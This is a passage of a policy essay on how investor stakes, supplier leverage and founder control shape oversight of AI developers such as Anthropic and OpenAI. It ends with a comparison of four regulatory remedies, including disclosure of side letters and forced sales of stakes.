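A supplier that is also a rival has leverage whether or not it can vote, but without votes it can't replace directors who refuse its requests. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to release a model before testing was finished, it could offer more chips or threaten a worse next contract, but the directors could refuse and keep their jobs. With enough votes, Amazon could choose directors who agreed with it. Supporters of founder control also argue that it lets leaders plan for the long term without worrying about each quarter's share price, as The Next Web notes.

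Having several backers also helps a developer, because each limits what the others can demand. If Google asked for too much, Anthropic could give its next contract to Amazon, which would welcome it. OpenAI's position improved in a similar way once it could buy computing from companies other than Microsoft.

However, the number of backers can be misleading. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which is about governments that depend on AI providers, argues that dividing power works as a check only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. Finding the smallest coalition that could do so is a hitting-set problem, which involves listing the suppliers that each path depends on and looking for the smallest group that includes at least one supplier from every path.

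Anthropic's sources of computing power use chips designed by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. TSMC manufactures the chips for all four companies, so it alone could block every source. This power does not depend on its small stake in Anthropic. The backers limit one another's power when they bargain over prices and contracts, but they provide much less protection if something goes wrong at a company they all rely on.

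The strongest argument for these stakes may be that investors might otherwise have bought the developers outright. Google bought the British AI developer DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google turned them down in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's founders have never needed Google's permission for such a change. The FTC staff study suggests that some of the later partnerships could have ended in takeovers too.

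If Microsoft had bought OpenAI in 2019 and Amazon had bought Anthropic in 2023, a few cloud companies would now control most of the leading American models. If nobody had invested, there might be fewer leading developers, which Davidson and colleagues would consider more dangerous. This argument for the arrangements is less convincing for recent deals. By November 2026 Anthropic could sell shares to the general public, so it didn't have to choose between selling stock to its suppliers and selling itself to one of them.

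### Seven founders and fewer outside checks

When investors give up power, it passes to others. At Anthropic, most of it went to the seven co-founders, whose special share carries 50.1% of the general vote. According to research on AI-enabled coups, the leaders of AI companies are among the people whose power most needs to be checked.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to act as a check on the company. But the founders and employees together can overrule it, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it may do without some of the usual safeguards, including a majority of independent directors.

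In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Frazier talked to Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School about what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita's earlier research gives reasons for doubt. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that company leaders have little incentive to protect workers, customers or the public at shareholders' expense. If so, shielding leaders from shareholders would mainly make them less accountable to anyone.

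Anthropic's disinterested trustees and its founders' pledges to give away stock partly address the concentration of power, but they do less to guard against a founder who wants power or is mistaken about what is safe.

It also isn't clear who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. OpenAI's written rule is clearer. A safety committee of its nonprofit can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or someone he designates decides. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the business's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

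If Amazon's and Google's Class N shares could vote like Class A shares and nothing else changed, the two companies would together cast about 14% of the general vote, and the founders' special share would still outvote everyone else. For the two companies to become a real check, Anthropic would also have to abolish that share.

Even then, shareholder votes would help against only some kinds of misconduct. Amazon and Google would surely object if the founders looted the company or used its models to break the law, because their stakes would lose value. They would have much less reason to object to a rushed release that made money. Votes are also slow, while a few insiders with exclusive access to a powerful system might need only days or weeks to do serious harm.

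Someone who can see inside a company may be a better check on it than a shareholder with a vote. In September 2026, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and became a non-voting observer on the board of its business. Investors have long used observer seats to protect their money, but a seat can also serve the public if the observer has nothing to gain from the company's profits.

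### Four remedies

The main proposals are to publish side letters, separate an investor's staff with information barriers, limit stakes in rival developers, and force investors to sell their stakes. Each would help with some routes to influence but do little about others.

| Remedy | Stakes in several rivals | Technical secrets | Costly safety delays | Hidden steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish side letters | Reveals some links | Reveals who has access | Reveals the conditions | Helps with written rights only |
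| Information barriers | Little effect | Helps most, but hard to check | No effect | Little effect |
| Limits on stakes in rivals | Helps most | Helps a little | No effect | Little effect |
| Forced sale | Helps with that investor | Supply contracts may still give access | May end future instalments, but bills remain | Ends rights tied to the shares |

Requiring developers to publish side letters would be the least burdensome of these measures. The rule would have to cover private companies, because investors often have the most leverage before a developer lists its shares. It would also need a broader test than the SEC's for what a company may redact. A sensible rule might require a developer to publish any investor right that concerns model releases, a model's behaviour or access to its training methods, and to give prices to a regulator in confidence. Investors could still make their wishes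 known through informal contact, such as phone calls, which the rule would not cover.

Information barriers have a close precedent. In 2010, the FTC let PepsiCo and Coca-Cola buy bottling companies that also distributed drinks for their rival Dr Pepper Snapple, but restricted which employees could see the rival's commercial plans. A similar order could let Google's cloud staff plan computing capacity for Anthropic without telling the Gemini team what Anthropic was building. The barrier would be weakest at the top, because Google's chief executive is responsible for both cloud and Gemini. Technical knowledge is also harder to contain than a marketing plan, because engineers who change teams take their knowledge of training methods with them.

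Limits on stakes in rival developers would have to count non-voting shares and convertible notes, or they would miss almost all the stakes in this field. A rule that let a major supplier own more than 5% of only one frontier developer would not affect Microsoft's current holdings, because its stake in Anthropic is too small to count. The rule could restrict Amazon if its investment in OpenAI grew large enough. Whichever developer a supplier had to drop would have less money, and there would perhaps be fewer strong developers. The rule would not limit Nvidia's power to decide who gets its chips.

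A forced sale would be the most drastic remedy. If Amazon and Google had to sell all their Anthropic shares, the new owners could vote them and would together cast about 15% of the general vote, but the founders would keep their majority.

If Google sold its shares in Anthropic, it would still supply Anthropic's chips but would have less reason to care how Anthropic was doing. If a late delivery cost Anthropic $1 billion of profit, Google would currently bear about $134 million of that through its shares. After a sale it would bear none, and might gain if customers switched to Gemini. A sale therefore makes most sense if the authorities have evidence that an investor has misused its position, or if the developer can easily buy its computing power elsewhere.

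None of the four would do much to constrain a developer's own leaders. For that, Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, security that even senior executives can't get around, and sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups so that no one has exclusive access. Sharing systems this way would conflict with information barriers if the groups included investors that build rival models. Governments, independent auditors and outside researchers would be safer choices, because they could monitor the founders without passing Anthropic's methods to a competing laboratory.
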